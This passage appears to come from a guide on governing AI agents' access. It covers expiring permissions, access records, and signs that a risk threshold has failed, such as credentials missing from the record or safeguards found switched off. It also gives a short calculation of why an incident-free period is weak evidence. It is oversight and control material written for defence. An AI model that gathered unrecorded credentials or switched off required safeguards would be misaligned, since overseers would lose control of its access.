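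People forget to report small changes, so the triggers shouldn't depend on memory. A company could set its permission system to refuse a new credential until someone updates the agent's access record. It could also let every permission expire after a few months unless someone renews it. Expiry is a nuisance, but it catches access that grew without anyone deciding it should.

Some signs suggest that the threshold itself has failed:

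- A system that passed causes the kind of harm the threshold was meant to prevent.
- Testers given an agent's real permissions succeed more often than the tolerance allows.
- Assessors keep finding credentials that aren't in the access record.
- Safeguards that the threshold requires turn out to be switched off.
- Managers approve exceptions so often that the rule no longer stops anything.

A period without incidents is weaker evidence that the threshold works. If the agent in the example made one destructive error per 10,000 sessions on average and ran 5,000 sessions a month, it would have about a 22% chance of going three months without one.
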